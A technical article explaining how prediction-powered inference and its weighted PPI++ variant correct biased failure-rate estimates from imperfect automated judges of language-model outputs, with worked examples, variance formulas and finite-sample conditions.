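# Prediction-powered inference for model failure rates with imperfect automated judges

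## Why the share of outputs a judge flags is not the failure rate

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for estimating a quantity from many easily obtained predictions and a small number of trusted measurements. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a tool for the sciences, with examples from proteomics, astronomy and ecology. Evaluators of language models are in a similar position. An automated judge can grade millions of outputs but is sometimes wrong, while human reviewers can grade perhaps a few hundred. The share of outputs the judge flags therefore reflects the judge's errors as well as the model's failures, and it can be several times larger or smaller than the true failure rate.

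### Failure rates and human labels

A failure is any output that the evaluator has decided to count as one, such as a reply that contains a factual error or breaks a harassment policy. Let Y = 1 if a careful human reviewer would mark an output as a failure, and Y = 0 if not. The failure rate, θ (theta), is the probability that Y = 1 for a random output from a stated distribution. The human label counts as the truth by definition, although human reviewers make errors too.

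A failure rate depends heavily on the distribution of inputs, so a report has to state that distribution. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model fails the harassment check on about 18% of a set of deliberately difficult conversations, while the estimate for conversations resembling ordinary traffic is about 0.056% of turns. The rate also depends on the unit counted. A Pinterest study, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), measures the share of a day's user views that went to violating content, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one.

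According to the same study, such a rate is hard to measure by hand because violations are often rare and human labelling is expensive. A random sample of n human labels estimates θ with a standard error of √(θ(1−θ)/n). If the true rate is 1%, 500 labels give a 95% margin of error of about ±0.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. Narrowing the margin to ±0.2 points takes about 9,500 labels. Many tasks also require expert labellers, and each new model requires new labels.

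### Judges and the two samples

A judge is a language model, classifier or test program that automatically marks each output as a failure or not. J is 1 if the judge flags the output and 0 if it does not. Judges can be expensive. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can replicate research papers, puts the cost of its judge at around $66 per submission, which is still much less than hiring an expert to grade the same work.

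The data for a judge-assisted estimate come in two parts. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, set them out in the form that suits failure rates:

- The labelled set is a small random sample of n outputs, each with both a human label and a judge verdict.
- The judged-only set is a much larger sample of N outputs from the same distribution, with judge verdicts alone.

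The judge has to mark the labelled set too, because the evaluator can find the judge's mistakes only on outputs a human has labelled. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the labelled set alone gives an estimate with high variance, and the judged-only set alone gives a biased one.

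### The four kinds of outcome

Take 100,000 outputs of which 1% are failures, and a judge that flags 80% of the failures and 5% of everything else. The expected counts are these:

| | Judge flags (J = 1) | Judge does not flag (J = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (Y = 1) | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Not a failure (Y = 0) | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

The 200 unflagged failures are misses, and the 4,950 flagged non-failures are false alarms. The judge's recall, r, is the share of true failures that it flags, here 800/1,000 = 80%. Its false-alarm rate, a, is the share of non-failures that it flags, here 4,950/99,000 = 5%.

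Three other quantities depend on both the judge and the failure rate. The flag rate, q, is the share of all outputs that the judge flags, which here is 5.75%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are failures. It equals rθ/q, which here is 800/5,750, or about 14%. Agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. It equals rθ + (1−a)(1−θ), which here is (800 + 94,050)/100,000, or just under 95%.

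Papers differ in what they code as 1, so it helps to check each one. Shen and Feng, with their co-authors, use 1 for a failure, but much of the field uses 1 for a correct or safe answer. Under that second convention, "sensitivity" is the share of good outputs that the judge passes (1 − a in the notation here), and "specificity" is the share of bad outputs that it catches (r).

### The bias of the flag rate

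Flags come from two sources. A share θ of outputs are failures, and the judge flags a fraction r of them; a share 1 − θ are not failures, and the judge flags a fraction a of those. Hence

q = rθ + a(1−θ).

Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias, the amount by which the flag rate is off on average:

q − θ = a(1−θ) − (1−r)θ.

The first term is the share of outputs that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are misses. In the table, the difference is 4,950 − 200 = 4,750 of 100,000 outputs, or 4.75 percentage points. An evaluator who treated this judge's flag rate as the failure rate would report 5.75% for a model that fails 1% of the time.

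Suppose the true rate is still 1%, but the judge is more cautious, with a recall of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 outputs, it catches 200 of the 1,000 failures and adds 99 false alarms, so the flag rate is about 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. This judge's precision is about 67%, much higher than the previous judge's. A reviewer who reads only the flagged outputs will find that most are real failures and may well be reassured, without seeing the 800 failures the judge missed.

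Having people check only the outputs the judge flags, a common shortcut, corrects for false alarms but not for missed failures. The check measures the judge's precision, and multiplying the flag rate by precision gives rθ, the share of all outputs that are failures the judge caught. This is 0.8% for the first judge and 0.2% for the second.

The two errors can cancel. For any imperfect judge, the bias is zero when false alarms and misses are equal in number, which happens at θ = a/(a + 1 − r). Below that failure rate the flag rate is too high, and above it the flag rate is too low. The crossing point is 20% for the first judge and about 0.12% for the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same crossing point for accuracy. Its example, converted to failures, is a judge with 70% recall and 10% false alarms, whose flag rate equals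 the failure rate only for a model that fails 25% of the time. An evaluator can't rely on the errors canceling, because confirming that they do requires knowing θ.

False alarms are hard to keep low enough when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 1%, there are 99 non-failures for every failure, so a judge with 80% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% for its errors to balance. The harassment estimate in the GPT-5.5 card is far lower, at 0.056% of turns. OpenAI took de-identified conversations, regenerated the last turn with the new model and labelled the results automatically. Its wording describes a flag rate, the share of turns that "would be marked as potentially violating" the policy. That figure could come from traffic with no violations if the judge had a false-alarm rate of 0.056%, or from traffic with a true violation rate of 0.112% if the judge missed half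 the violations and raised no false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that its estimates sometimes have significant biases, but its evidence comes from comparing real and regenerated conversations, which would not reveal a judge error common to both. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly warns that conversations involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers considerably.

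Evaluators still usually publish uncorrected shares. Lee and colleagues say that evaluators commonly report the proportion of answers a judge marks as correct, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, adds that these reports often lack confidence intervals.

### More judge verdicts do not help

A confidence interval is a range that an evaluator computes from the data by a rule. The rule's coverage is how often the range contains the true value θ over repeated samples, and a 95% interval should have coverage of at least 95%. Coverage describes the rule because any single interval either contains θ or does not.

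The usual interval for a proportion, applied to the flag rate q, is q ± 1.96√(q(1−q)/N). With 10,000 verdicts from the first judge, it runs from about 5.3% to 6.2%. With a million, it runs from 5.70% to 5.80%. Increasing N reduces random error but not bias, so the interval becomes ten times narrower but stays centered on the judge's flag rate of 5.75%. The true value of 1% is already about twenty standard errors away with 10,000 verdicts, so coverage is practically zero at both sample sizes.

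The bias also distorts comparisons between two models graded by the same judge. If r and a are the same for both models, the difference between their flag rates is (r − a) times the true difference, so the flag rates rank the models correctly if r exceeds a, but understate the gap. With the first judge, a model that fails 2% of the time has a flag rate of 6.5%, and a model that fails 1% of the time has a flag rate of 5.75%. Halving the failure rate therefore lowers the flag rate by only about an eighth. If the better model's writing style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%, its flag rate becomes about 6.7%, which is higher than that of the model that fails twice as often.

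The same judge does behave differently depending on which model it is judging. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions and estimated r − a at 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) re-scored ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, using Llama 3 70B's answers in place of the answer key. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but the resulting ranking was still very different from the one the answer key gives.

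### Agreement with humans

Agreement with human labels, the usual defence of a raw judge score, is weak evidence when failures are rare. A judge that never flags anything has r = 0 and a = 0, and its flag rate is zero whatever the model does. If the true failure rate is 1%, this judge still agrees with the human label 99% of the time. The judge in the table detects four in five failures but agrees only 95% of the time, so choosing between the two by agreement would favour the one that provides no information.

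Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. The judge that never flags an output has a kappa of zero, which reveals the problem. Kappa is less helpful for the other two judges. It is about 0.22 for the judge with 80% recall and 0.30 for the judge with 20% recall, because the first judge's false alarms lower its kappa so much. Neither value indicates the size or even the direction of the bias, and Dorner and colleagues prove a similar general result for the agreement rate.

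In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) describes how published research makes this mistake. A team compares a judge with a small sample of human scores, reports "substantial agreement", and then runs its statistical tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. In one demonstration, the researchers combine several judges, hold out a validation set and have two people rate a random subset, yet they still get a highly significant finding that is entirely false. They already had human ratings that could have corrected the estimate, but they used them only to justify trusting the judge.

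### A bound that survives a bad judge

For safety decisions, the upper confidence bound usually matters most. This is a number U, computed from the data, that is at least the true failure rate with a stated probability, such as 95%. Suppose an evaluator approves a model only when the 95% bound is below some limit. If the bound has its stated coverage, a model whose failure rate is at or above the limit passes at most 5% of the time. Feng and colleagues set up certification this way, as a test that controls the probability of approving an unsafe model.

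A bound computed from the raw flag rate doesn't provide that protection. For a model that fails 1% of the time, 10,000 verdicts from the cautious judge (20% recall) give a bound of about 0.4%, so the model would almost always pass a 0.5% limit.

Prediction-powered inference and related methods are designed to give an interval or an upper bound that keeps its coverage whatever the values of r and a. Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how good the predictions are. A less accurate judge gives a wider interval, but the interval should still be valid. The guarantee comes from the labelled set, whose n outputs are a random sample from the same distribution as the other N. The judge's average error on the labelled outputs is therefore an unbiased estimate of its average error on the rest.

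## How prediction-powered inference corrects the judge

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the judge's flag rate and corrects it using an estimate of its error. The evaluator doesn't need to identify the judge's individual mistakes on outputs that only the judge has assessed.

### The estimator

The evaluator first computes the flag rate on the judged-only set. This number estimates q, not θ. Then, for each output in the labelled set, the evaluator subtracts the judge's verdict from the human label. The difference Y − J is 1 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when the judge and the human agree, so its average, the share of misses minus the share of false alarms, estimates θ − q. The PPI estimate is the sum:

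θ̂ = (flag rate on the judged-only set) + (average of Y − J on the labelled set).

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the correction the "rectifier". They define it as the average of J − Y and subtract it, which is equivalent to adding the average of Y − J.

The proof that θ̂ is unbiased takes two lines. Write E for the average over repeated samples. Then

E[θ̂] = E[J] + E[Y − J]

= q + (θ − q) = θ.

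The proof doesn't use the judge's recall or false-alarm rate, so the evaluator doesn't have to know them. The result holds even for a judge that flags at random or gets every verdict backwards. It also holds at every sample size, as Chen and colleagues point out. The proof requires that both samples come from the same distribution and that the evaluator chose the judge without using the labelled outputs. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes the same argument for surveys, with predicted answers for a large population file and real answers from a small sample.

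A correction is valid only for the model whose outputs the humans labelled. If an evaluator comparing two models pools the labels and computes one correction for both, it shifts both estimates by the same amount and cancels out of the difference, leaving the raw gap in flag rates. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows this cancellation for randomized trials in which a program scores the texts of a treated group and a control group. In the earlier case of the writing style that raised the judge's false-alarm rate, a pooled correction would still rank the better model below the worse one, even with more labels. Computing a separate correction for each model removes the problem.

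### Variance and the confidence interval

The two parts of θ̂ come from separate samples, so their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = q(1−q)/N + Var(Y−J)/n.

A single verdict J is 0 or 1 with average q, so its variance is q(1−q), and averaging N verdicts divides that by N. For the correction, note that (Y−J)² is 1 whenever the judge and the human disagree and 0 otherwise. Its average is therefore the disagreement rate, and subtracting the square of the average of Y − J gives the variance:

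Var(Y−J) = a(1−θ) + (1−r)θ − (θ−q)².

Chen and colleagues give the same formula in terms of sensitivity and specificity. When the judge's bias is small, Var(Y−J) is almost equal to the disagreement rate. The judge's agreement with humans therefore largely determines the width of the corrected interval, although it is a poor measure of the judge's bias.

The judged-only term, q(1−q)/N, is the variance from estimating the flag rate from a sample. An evaluator can easily shrink it by running the judge on more outputs. The correction term, Var(Y−J)/n, is the variance from estimating the judge's average error, and only more human labels or a better judge will reduce it. Since N is often a hundred times n, the correction term usually accounts for nearly all of the total variance. The judged-only term matters only when N is not much larger than n, or when the judge almost never disagrees with the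 human.

For a 95% interval, the evaluator replaces each unknown quantity with its sample value:

θ̂ ± 1.96 √( q̂(1−q̂)/N + V̂/n ),

where q̂ is the flag rate on the judged-only set and V̂ is the variance of Y − J on the labelled set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the coverage of this interval reaches at least 95% as both samples grow. The factor 1.96 comes from a normal approximation, which can fail badly when the labelled set contains few or no failures.

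### A worked example

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 outputs and find 50 failures. The judge flags 40 of those failures and 30 of the other 950 outputs.

| Labelled set | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not a failure | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The judge then marks another 100,000 outputs from the same distribution and flags 7.2% of them. On the labelled set, it missed 10 failures and raised 30 false alarms, so the average of Y − J is (10 − 30)/1,000, or −2.0 percentage points. The PPI estimate is 7.2% − 2.0% = 5.2%.

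The judge and the human disagree on 4% of the labelled outputs, so V̂ = 0.04 − 0.02² = 0.0396, and the correction term is 0.0396/1,000 = 0.0000396. The judged-only term is 0.072 × 0.928/100,000, or about 0.0000007, less than 2% of the total. The square root of the sum is about 0.00635, which gives a half-width of 1.24 percentage points and an interval from 3.96% to 6.44%.

The human labels alone give an estimate of 5.0% with a half-width of 1.35 points, an interval of 3.65% to 6.35%. PPI reduces the variance by about 15%, roughly as much as 180 more human labels would. That is a modest gain from 100,000 judge verdicts, although the verdicts may still cost less than the extra labels.

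The two estimates differ because the judge flagged 7.0% of the labelled outputs but 7.2% of the larger set. The labelled sample probably contained slightly fewer failures than usual, and PPI adds the missing 0.2 points to the human estimate. Rearranging the formula makes this explicit:

θ̂ = (human failure rate on the labelled set) + (judged-only flag rate − labelled-set flag rate).

Once there are 100,000 judge verdicts, adding human labels narrows the interval much more than adding verdicts. Increasing the verdicts to a million reduces the half-width only from 1.24 to 1.23 points, while increasing the human labels from 1,000 to 2,000 reduces it to about 0.89. But if the judged-only set had only 1,000 outputs, the half-width would be about 2.0 points, much wider than with human labels alone. In this example, PPI needs about 8,500 judged-only outputs to match the half-width from human labels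 alone.

An evaluator may instead want the failure rate in one fixed batch, such as a day's logs. If the judge has marked the whole batch and reviewers have labelled a random part of it, the batch's flag rate is known exactly. The judged-only term then disappears and, as Mozer explains, the correction term is multiplied by 1 − n/N. For a batch of 100,000 outputs with 1,000 labels, the interval's width barely changes. However, the interval now covers only the failure rate in that batch, not the rate at which the model will fail on new inputs of the same kind.

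### When the judge makes the estimate worse

PPI is unbiased with any judge, but a poor judge can make it less precise than the human labels on their own. The variance of the difference is

Var(Y−J) = Var(Y) + Var(J) − 2Cov(Y,J),

where the covariance, Cov(Y,J), measures how strongly the verdicts track the human labels. When N is very large, PPI improves on human labels only if 2Cov(Y,J) exceeds Var(J). Otherwise the judge adds more noise than it removes.

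For yes-or-no verdicts, this condition means that the share of failures among flagged outputs must exceed the share among unflagged outputs by more than 50 percentage points. In the worked example, the shares are 57% and 1%, a gap of 56 points, so the judge only just helps. When failures are rare, the share among unflagged outputs is usually close to zero, so the condition is roughly that more than half of the judge's flags must be correct.

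The first judge from the previous section, with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, fails this test because its precision is only 14% when the true failure rate is 1%. With 1,000 human labels and 100,000 judge verdicts, PPI gives a typical half-width of 1.38 points, while human labels alone give 0.62. The variance is about five times as large, so using this judge is like discarding about four out of five human labels.

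Chen and colleagues observe that PPI uses the judge's verdict as its prediction of the human label. It therefore counts every flag as a whole failure, although only about 14% of this judge's flags are failures, and the correction has to remove all the excess. A labelled set of 1,000 will contain about 50 false alarms, and that number will typically vary by about seven through chance. A difference of seven shifts the estimate by 0.7 percentage points, when the rate being estimated is only 1%.

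The cautious judge does slightly better than no judge. It catches only 20% of failures, but two-thirds of its flags are correct, and the half-width is about 0.59 points. Choosing a judge by recall would favor the other judge, which makes the estimate worse.

Dorner and colleagues also warn that PPI does worse than human labels alone when the correlation between the judge and the truth is small. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show how an evaluator can check this in advance. For binary labels, they calculate each method's variance from guesses at the flag rate, the precision and the share of unflagged outputs that are not failures. The usual remedy is to multiply the judge's contribution by a weight λ, so that a weak judge counts for less.

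### Older versions of the same estimator

The survey statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published this formula in 1976 as the difference estimator, almost fifty years before it was called PPI. They assumed that a statistician had a prediction for every member of a population, perhaps from a regression on census records, but true answers only for a sample. The statistician averages the predictions over the whole population and adds the average prediction error in the sample. Mozer shows that this is algebraically identical to PPI for a mean. PPI's main attraction is often said to be that its answer is valid however bad the predictions are. In Mozer's account, this property defines the whole family of "model-assisted" survey methods.

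Research on measurement error arrived at the same sampling design separately. Erdem (1984), in *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, credits Tenenbein with introducing double sampling in papers from 1970 to 1972. An investigator classifies many units with a cheap device that makes mistakes, and a smaller number with both the cheap device and an expensive one that makes none. An evaluator collects data for PPI in the same way, with a judge as the cheap device and a human reviewer as the expensive one. Unlike plain PPI, Tenenbein's estimate uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the failure rate and error rates that make the observed counts most probable. According to Chen and colleagues, for binary labels this is equivalent in large samples to PPI with the best possible weight on the judge, so it avoids the loss of precision that a weak judge can cause.

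Erdem adds a third level, in which satellite data are checked against aerial photographs, and the photographs against ground visits. An evaluator could do the same with a small classifier, a large language model and a human. Erdem's method assumes that the two imperfect classifiers make their errors independently, which would be a risky assumption for two language models with similar training. His advice to record the imperfect classifications before the true ones is easier to apply to model evaluation. Anyone who adjusts the imperfect classifications to fit the true ones will exaggerate their accuracy.

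Statisticians use the same idea in simulation, where a control variate is a quantity with a known average that tends to rise and fall with the one being estimated. If its average in a sample is below the known average, the statistician adjusts the estimate upwards, as PPI did in the worked example when the labelled set contained too few flags. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) rewrites the weighted version of PPI in this form, as an estimate from labelled data plus an adjustment that averages zero.

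Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied control variates to the evaluation of language systems well before PPI was named. They collected 10,000 human judgments of news summaries and answers to questions, and combined them with automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a text by its overlap with a reference text. The method reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7–13%, largely because the metrics were poor predictors of human judgment on individual outputs. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE and human judgment on individual answers was 0.31, even though ROUGE tracked human judgment well when comparing systems by their average scores. Disagreement among the human raters also limited the savings. Chaganty and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimator using the same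 information has a lower worst-case variance, so a better formula would not have solved the problem.

Doubly robust estimation, from the literature on missing data, perhaps best explains why a bad judge doesn't spoil the estimate. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) describes methods that combine two models, one that predicts the missing outcomes and one that gives the probability that each outcome is observed. In large samples the estimate is right if either model is correct. Mani and colleagues note that PPI is a special case of one such method. The judge supplies the predictions, and the missing outcomes are the uncollected human labels. Because the evaluator chose at random which outputs to label, the second model is correct by design, so the judge's predictions don't have to be accurate.

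That protection depends on choosing the conversations to label at random. If reviewers labelled only the conversations that users complained about, both models could be wrong. Kang and Schafer simulated a case in which both were moderately wrong, and none of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than predicting the missing values by regression.

### What the 2023 paper added

Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator of a mean is the difference estimator from the survey literature. Their main contribution was to extend the correction to many other quantities. The analyst computes an answer as if the predictions were real data, uses the labelled set to measure how prediction errors distort that answer, and allows for the uncertainty in both steps. This works for quantiles such as the median, for the coefficients of linear and logistic regressions, and for any other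 quantity that minimizes a convex loss function. An evaluator could therefore estimate the median score of a model's answers as well as the model's failure rate.

The predictor can be a black-box machine learning model trained on other data, and Angelopoulos and colleagues released a Python package that carries out the calculations. A 2020 method by Wang and colleagues had a similar aim but relied on assumptions about how predictions relate to true outcomes, and *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) warns that it may not give valid results in general. Prediction-powered inference needs no such assumptions, and some versions of its intervals do not depend on large-sample approximations.

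The researchers tested the method on six scientific datasets in which every item already had a trusted label. They repeatedly kept the labels for a random subset and hid the rest, so that they could compare each interval with the answer from the full data. Intervals that treated the predictions as correct missed the true answer in all six applications. The researchers then counted the labels needed to reach a statistically significant conclusion in each case, with PPI and with labelled data alone.

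| Application | Labels with PPI | Labels without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 316 | 799 |
| Spiral galaxies | 189 | 449 |
| Gene expression | 764 | 900 |
| Amazon deforestation | 21 | 35 |
| Health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 |
| Income | 177 | 282 |

The reduction in labels needed ranges from about 15% for gene expression to 60% for protein structure. The deforestation result may be unreliable, since 21 labels are very few for an interval based on a normal approximation.

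Of the six studies, the galaxy study is the closest to estimating a failure rate. Volunteers had classified images of galaxies, a computer vision model predicted their answers, and the goal was to estimate the share of galaxies with spiral arms. PPI needed 58% fewer labels to show that this share was above 20%. A failure rate of 1% or less is a much harder target, because plain PPI saves labels only if the judge raises fewer false alarms than the number of failures it catches.

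## Choosing how much weight the judge gets

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ, which the evaluator estimates from the data, to keep a judge with many false alarms from making the estimate worse. With enough human labels, the weighted estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone, but with few labels it can be less precise because the evaluator has to estimate both the failure rate and the weight from the same small sample.

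### The weighted estimator

The PPI++ estimate of a failure rate is

θ̂ = (human failure rate on the labelled set) + λ × (judged-only flag rate − labelled-set flag rate).

Setting λ = 0 removes the judge and leaves the human-only estimate, while λ = 1 gives plain PPI. The two flag rates have the same expected value, so their difference averages zero. Any weight that the evaluator fixes without looking at the labelled set therefore leaves the estimate unbiased, and the choice affects only the variance:

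Var(θ̂) = Var(Y)/n − 2λ Cov(Y,J)/n + λ² Var(J) (1/n + 1/N).

The first term is the variance of the human-only estimate. The second is the reduction that comes from the judge's agreement with the human labels, and the third is the noise that the judge adds. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = Cov(Y,J) / ((1 + n/N) Var(J)).

With the ideal weight, the variance is Var(Y)/n multiplied by 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. This factor is never above 1, so adding the judge never makes the variance higher than it would be with the human labels alone.

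The variance is a parabola in λ, so any weight between 0 and 2λ* gives a lower variance than human labels alone, and plain PPI helps only if λ* is above one half. For yes-or-no verdicts, Cov(Y,J)/Var(J) equals the share of failures among flagged outputs minus the share among unflagged ones, so this condition is the 50-point rule from the previous section. A weight that is 20% too high or too low loses only 4% of the gain.

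In the worked example, the judge flagged 70 of the 1,000 labelled outputs, including 40 of the 50 failures, so Cov(Y,J) = 0.040 − 0.050 × 0.070 = 0.0365. Var(J) is about 0.066, so λ is 0.0365/(1.01 × 0.066), or about 0.55. The estimate becomes 5.0% + 0.55 × 0.2% = 5.1%, with a half-width of 1.02 points. The variance is 43% lower than with human labels alone, which is equivalent to adding about 740 human labels, compared with 180 for plain PPI.

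The weight matters even more for the two judges from the first section. The table gives typical half-widths, in percentage points, for 1,000 human labels and 100,000 judge verdicts, assuming the evaluator knows the best weight.

| Judge | Best λ | Human labels alone | Plain PPI | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 5% failures | 0.55 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.02 |
| 80% recall, 5% false alarms, 1% failures | 0.14 | 0.62 | 1.38 | 0.58 |
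| 20% recall, 0.1% false alarms, 1% failures | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

With a weight of 0.14, the second judge slightly improves the estimate instead of making it much worse, because each of its flags now counts roughly in line with how well it predicts a failure.

### Why a yes-or-no verdict needs nothing more

A cleverer formula would not give a more precise estimate from the same verdicts, at least in large samples. Chen and colleagues show this with semiparametric efficiency theory, which gives the lowest large-sample variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach. To reach it, the evaluator converts each verdict into the probability that the output is a failure, E[Y given J], which in the worked example is 0.57 for a flagged output and 0.01 for an unflagged one. The evaluator then averages these probabilities over all the outputs and adds the average error on the labelled set,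 as in plain PPI.

With only two possible verdicts, the translation is always a straight line, which here starts at 0.01 and adds 0.56 for a flag. The starting value cancels out of the PPI formula, so only the slope matters, and λ* is that slope divided by 1 + n/N, which is close to 1. PPI++ with the best weight is therefore equivalent to the efficient estimator among methods that use the verdict alone. An evaluator who also uses the topic of the conversation or the judge's confidence may do better.

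Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 outputs, with human labels for 1–10% of them, and found that PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than plain PPI's. They then compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' replies, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 40 to 50 human votes as the labelled set. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27–30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 35–44 with plain PPI. These results support tuning the judge's weight, but they don't show whether the judges were worth using, because the comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human votes alone.

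### Graded scores

Many judges give a score, such as a severity from 1 to 3, instead of a verdict. PPI++ can multiply the score by a constant, but the failure rate may not rise linearly with the score. Suppose 90% of outputs score 1, 6% score 2 and 4% score 3, and the failure rates at those scores are 1%, 5% and 80%. With a very large judged-only set, the best single weight on the raw score reduces the variance by about 44%. Replacing each score with its failure rate reduces it by about 57%.

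This replacement is called recalibration. In the example, flagging every output with a score of 3 would work almost as well as recalibrating, and better than using the raw score, because nearly all the information is in the difference between a 2 and a 3.

Chen and colleagues simulated a similar problem, with a continuous quality measure and a judge that sorted outputs into three classes. When average quality rose in equal steps from class to class, all the corrected methods gave the same interval width. As the third class's average moved further from the other two, recalibrated estimates became clearly more precise than PPI++, which remained slightly more precise than plain PPI. Coverage stayed close to the stated level for all the methods, so translating the judge's classes poorly into quality values widens the interval without making it invalid.

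The evaluator has to use the human labels to learn how the judge's scores translate into failure rates. When the scale has many levels, each level has few labels, so fitting a smooth curve with two or three parameters is safer than estimating a separate failure rate for every score.

### The claim that PPI++ never does worse

Angelopoulos and colleagues write in the abstract of *PPI++* that their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but their proof is asymptotic. As n and N grow, the estimated weight converges to λ* and the variance to the minimum above. In simulations, they added noise to the true values to create predictions of varying quality. Consistent with the theory, PPI++ performed like plain PPI when the noise was low, like the human-only estimate when it was high, and better than both in between.

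Mani and colleagues point out that a judge is most valuable when human labels are scarce, which is where an asymptotic guarantee says least. They worked out the exact variance for any number of labels, assuming an unlimited judged-only set. Their main result is for a cross-fitted version of PPI++. The evaluator splits the labelled set into halves, uses each half to choose the weight for the other, and averages the two estimates. The variance has four parts:

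- the variance of the human-only estimate, Var(Y)/n
- minus the gain from the judge, Cov(Y,J)²/(n Var(J))
- plus the cost of estimating the covariance, which is the average squared error of that estimate divided by n Var(J)
- plus a smaller term that arises because each half plays both roles.

If the average squared error in the estimated covariance is larger than the square of the true covariance, the judge makes the estimate worse. As the number of labels n grows, the gain shrinks as 1/n and the two penalties shrink as 1/n², so the penalties disappear from the asymptotic theory. Any judge with a non-zero correlation will therefore help eventually, but it may take many labels.

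When both the labels and the predictions follow a Gaussian distribution, the condition depends only on their correlation ρ. If the evaluator uses all n human labels both to choose the weight and to estimate the rate, ρ must exceed 1/√(n−2). For the cross-fitted version, ρ must exceed 1/√(n/2−2), because each weight comes from only n/2 labels. An earlier version of the paper by Mani and colleagues uses n for the number of labels in one half, so its formulas look different.

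| Human labels | Minimum ρ, all labels used twice | Minimum ρ, cross-fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

An evaluator with few labels can't easily check whether a judge meets these thresholds. If a judge guesses at random, its measured correlation on n labels will typically differ from zero by about 1/√n, which is roughly the threshold. In the Chatbot Arena data, both judges had an estimated r − a of 0.14 when they compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B, which implies a correlation of about 0.14. With 49 labels, the thresholds are 0.15 and 0.21. The judges may have been slightly harmful, or 0.14 may be an underestimate.

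A judge that guesses at random does little harm. With n labels, cross-fitting with such a judge multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(n−2), an increase of about 4% when n = 50. A judge that is informative but rarely flags anything can do more harm.

### Yes-or-no labels need more data

The Gaussian rule works reasonably well when failures and flags are both common. When both are rare, the required correlation is much higher. For binary labels, the earlier version by Mani and colleagues gives an exact condition for one half of the split to beat the human labels in that half. Write m for the number of labels in a half. The condition is

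(ρ − A)² > A² + m/(m² − 2),

where, in terms of the flag rate and failure rate,

A = (m−1)/(2(m²−2)) × (1−2q)(1−2θ) / √(q(1−q)θ(1−θ)).

If failures and flags are both rare, A is positive and can be large. For a judge that does better than chance, ρ must then exceed A + √(A² + m/(m²−2)). The paper's simplified condition subtracts A instead of adding it, so its threshold is too low in this case.

To show how much difference this makes, the table gives the number of human labels at which cross-fitted PPI++ starts to beat using human labels alone, first by the Gaussian rule and then by the exact variance formula for yes-or-no data.

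| Judge | ρ | Labels by the Gaussian rule | Labels by the exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 5% failures | 0.66 | 10 | about 70 |
| 80% recall, 5% false alarms, 1% failures | 0.32 | 24 | about 280 |
| 20% recall, 0.1% false alarms, 1% failures | 0.36 | 20 | about 1,700 |

The third judge has a slightly higher correlation than the second but needs six times as many labels. It catches only one failure per 500 outputs on average, so with 1,000 labels each half will contain about one caught failure. The best weight is about 0.65, but a half with no caught failures gives a weight near zero, and a half with two gives about 1.3. The half-width is typically 0.64 points, worse than the 0.62 from human labels alone. Plain PPI does better, at 0.59, because it doesn't estimate a weight. With 100 labels, the cross-fitted estimate has about three times the variance of the human-only one.

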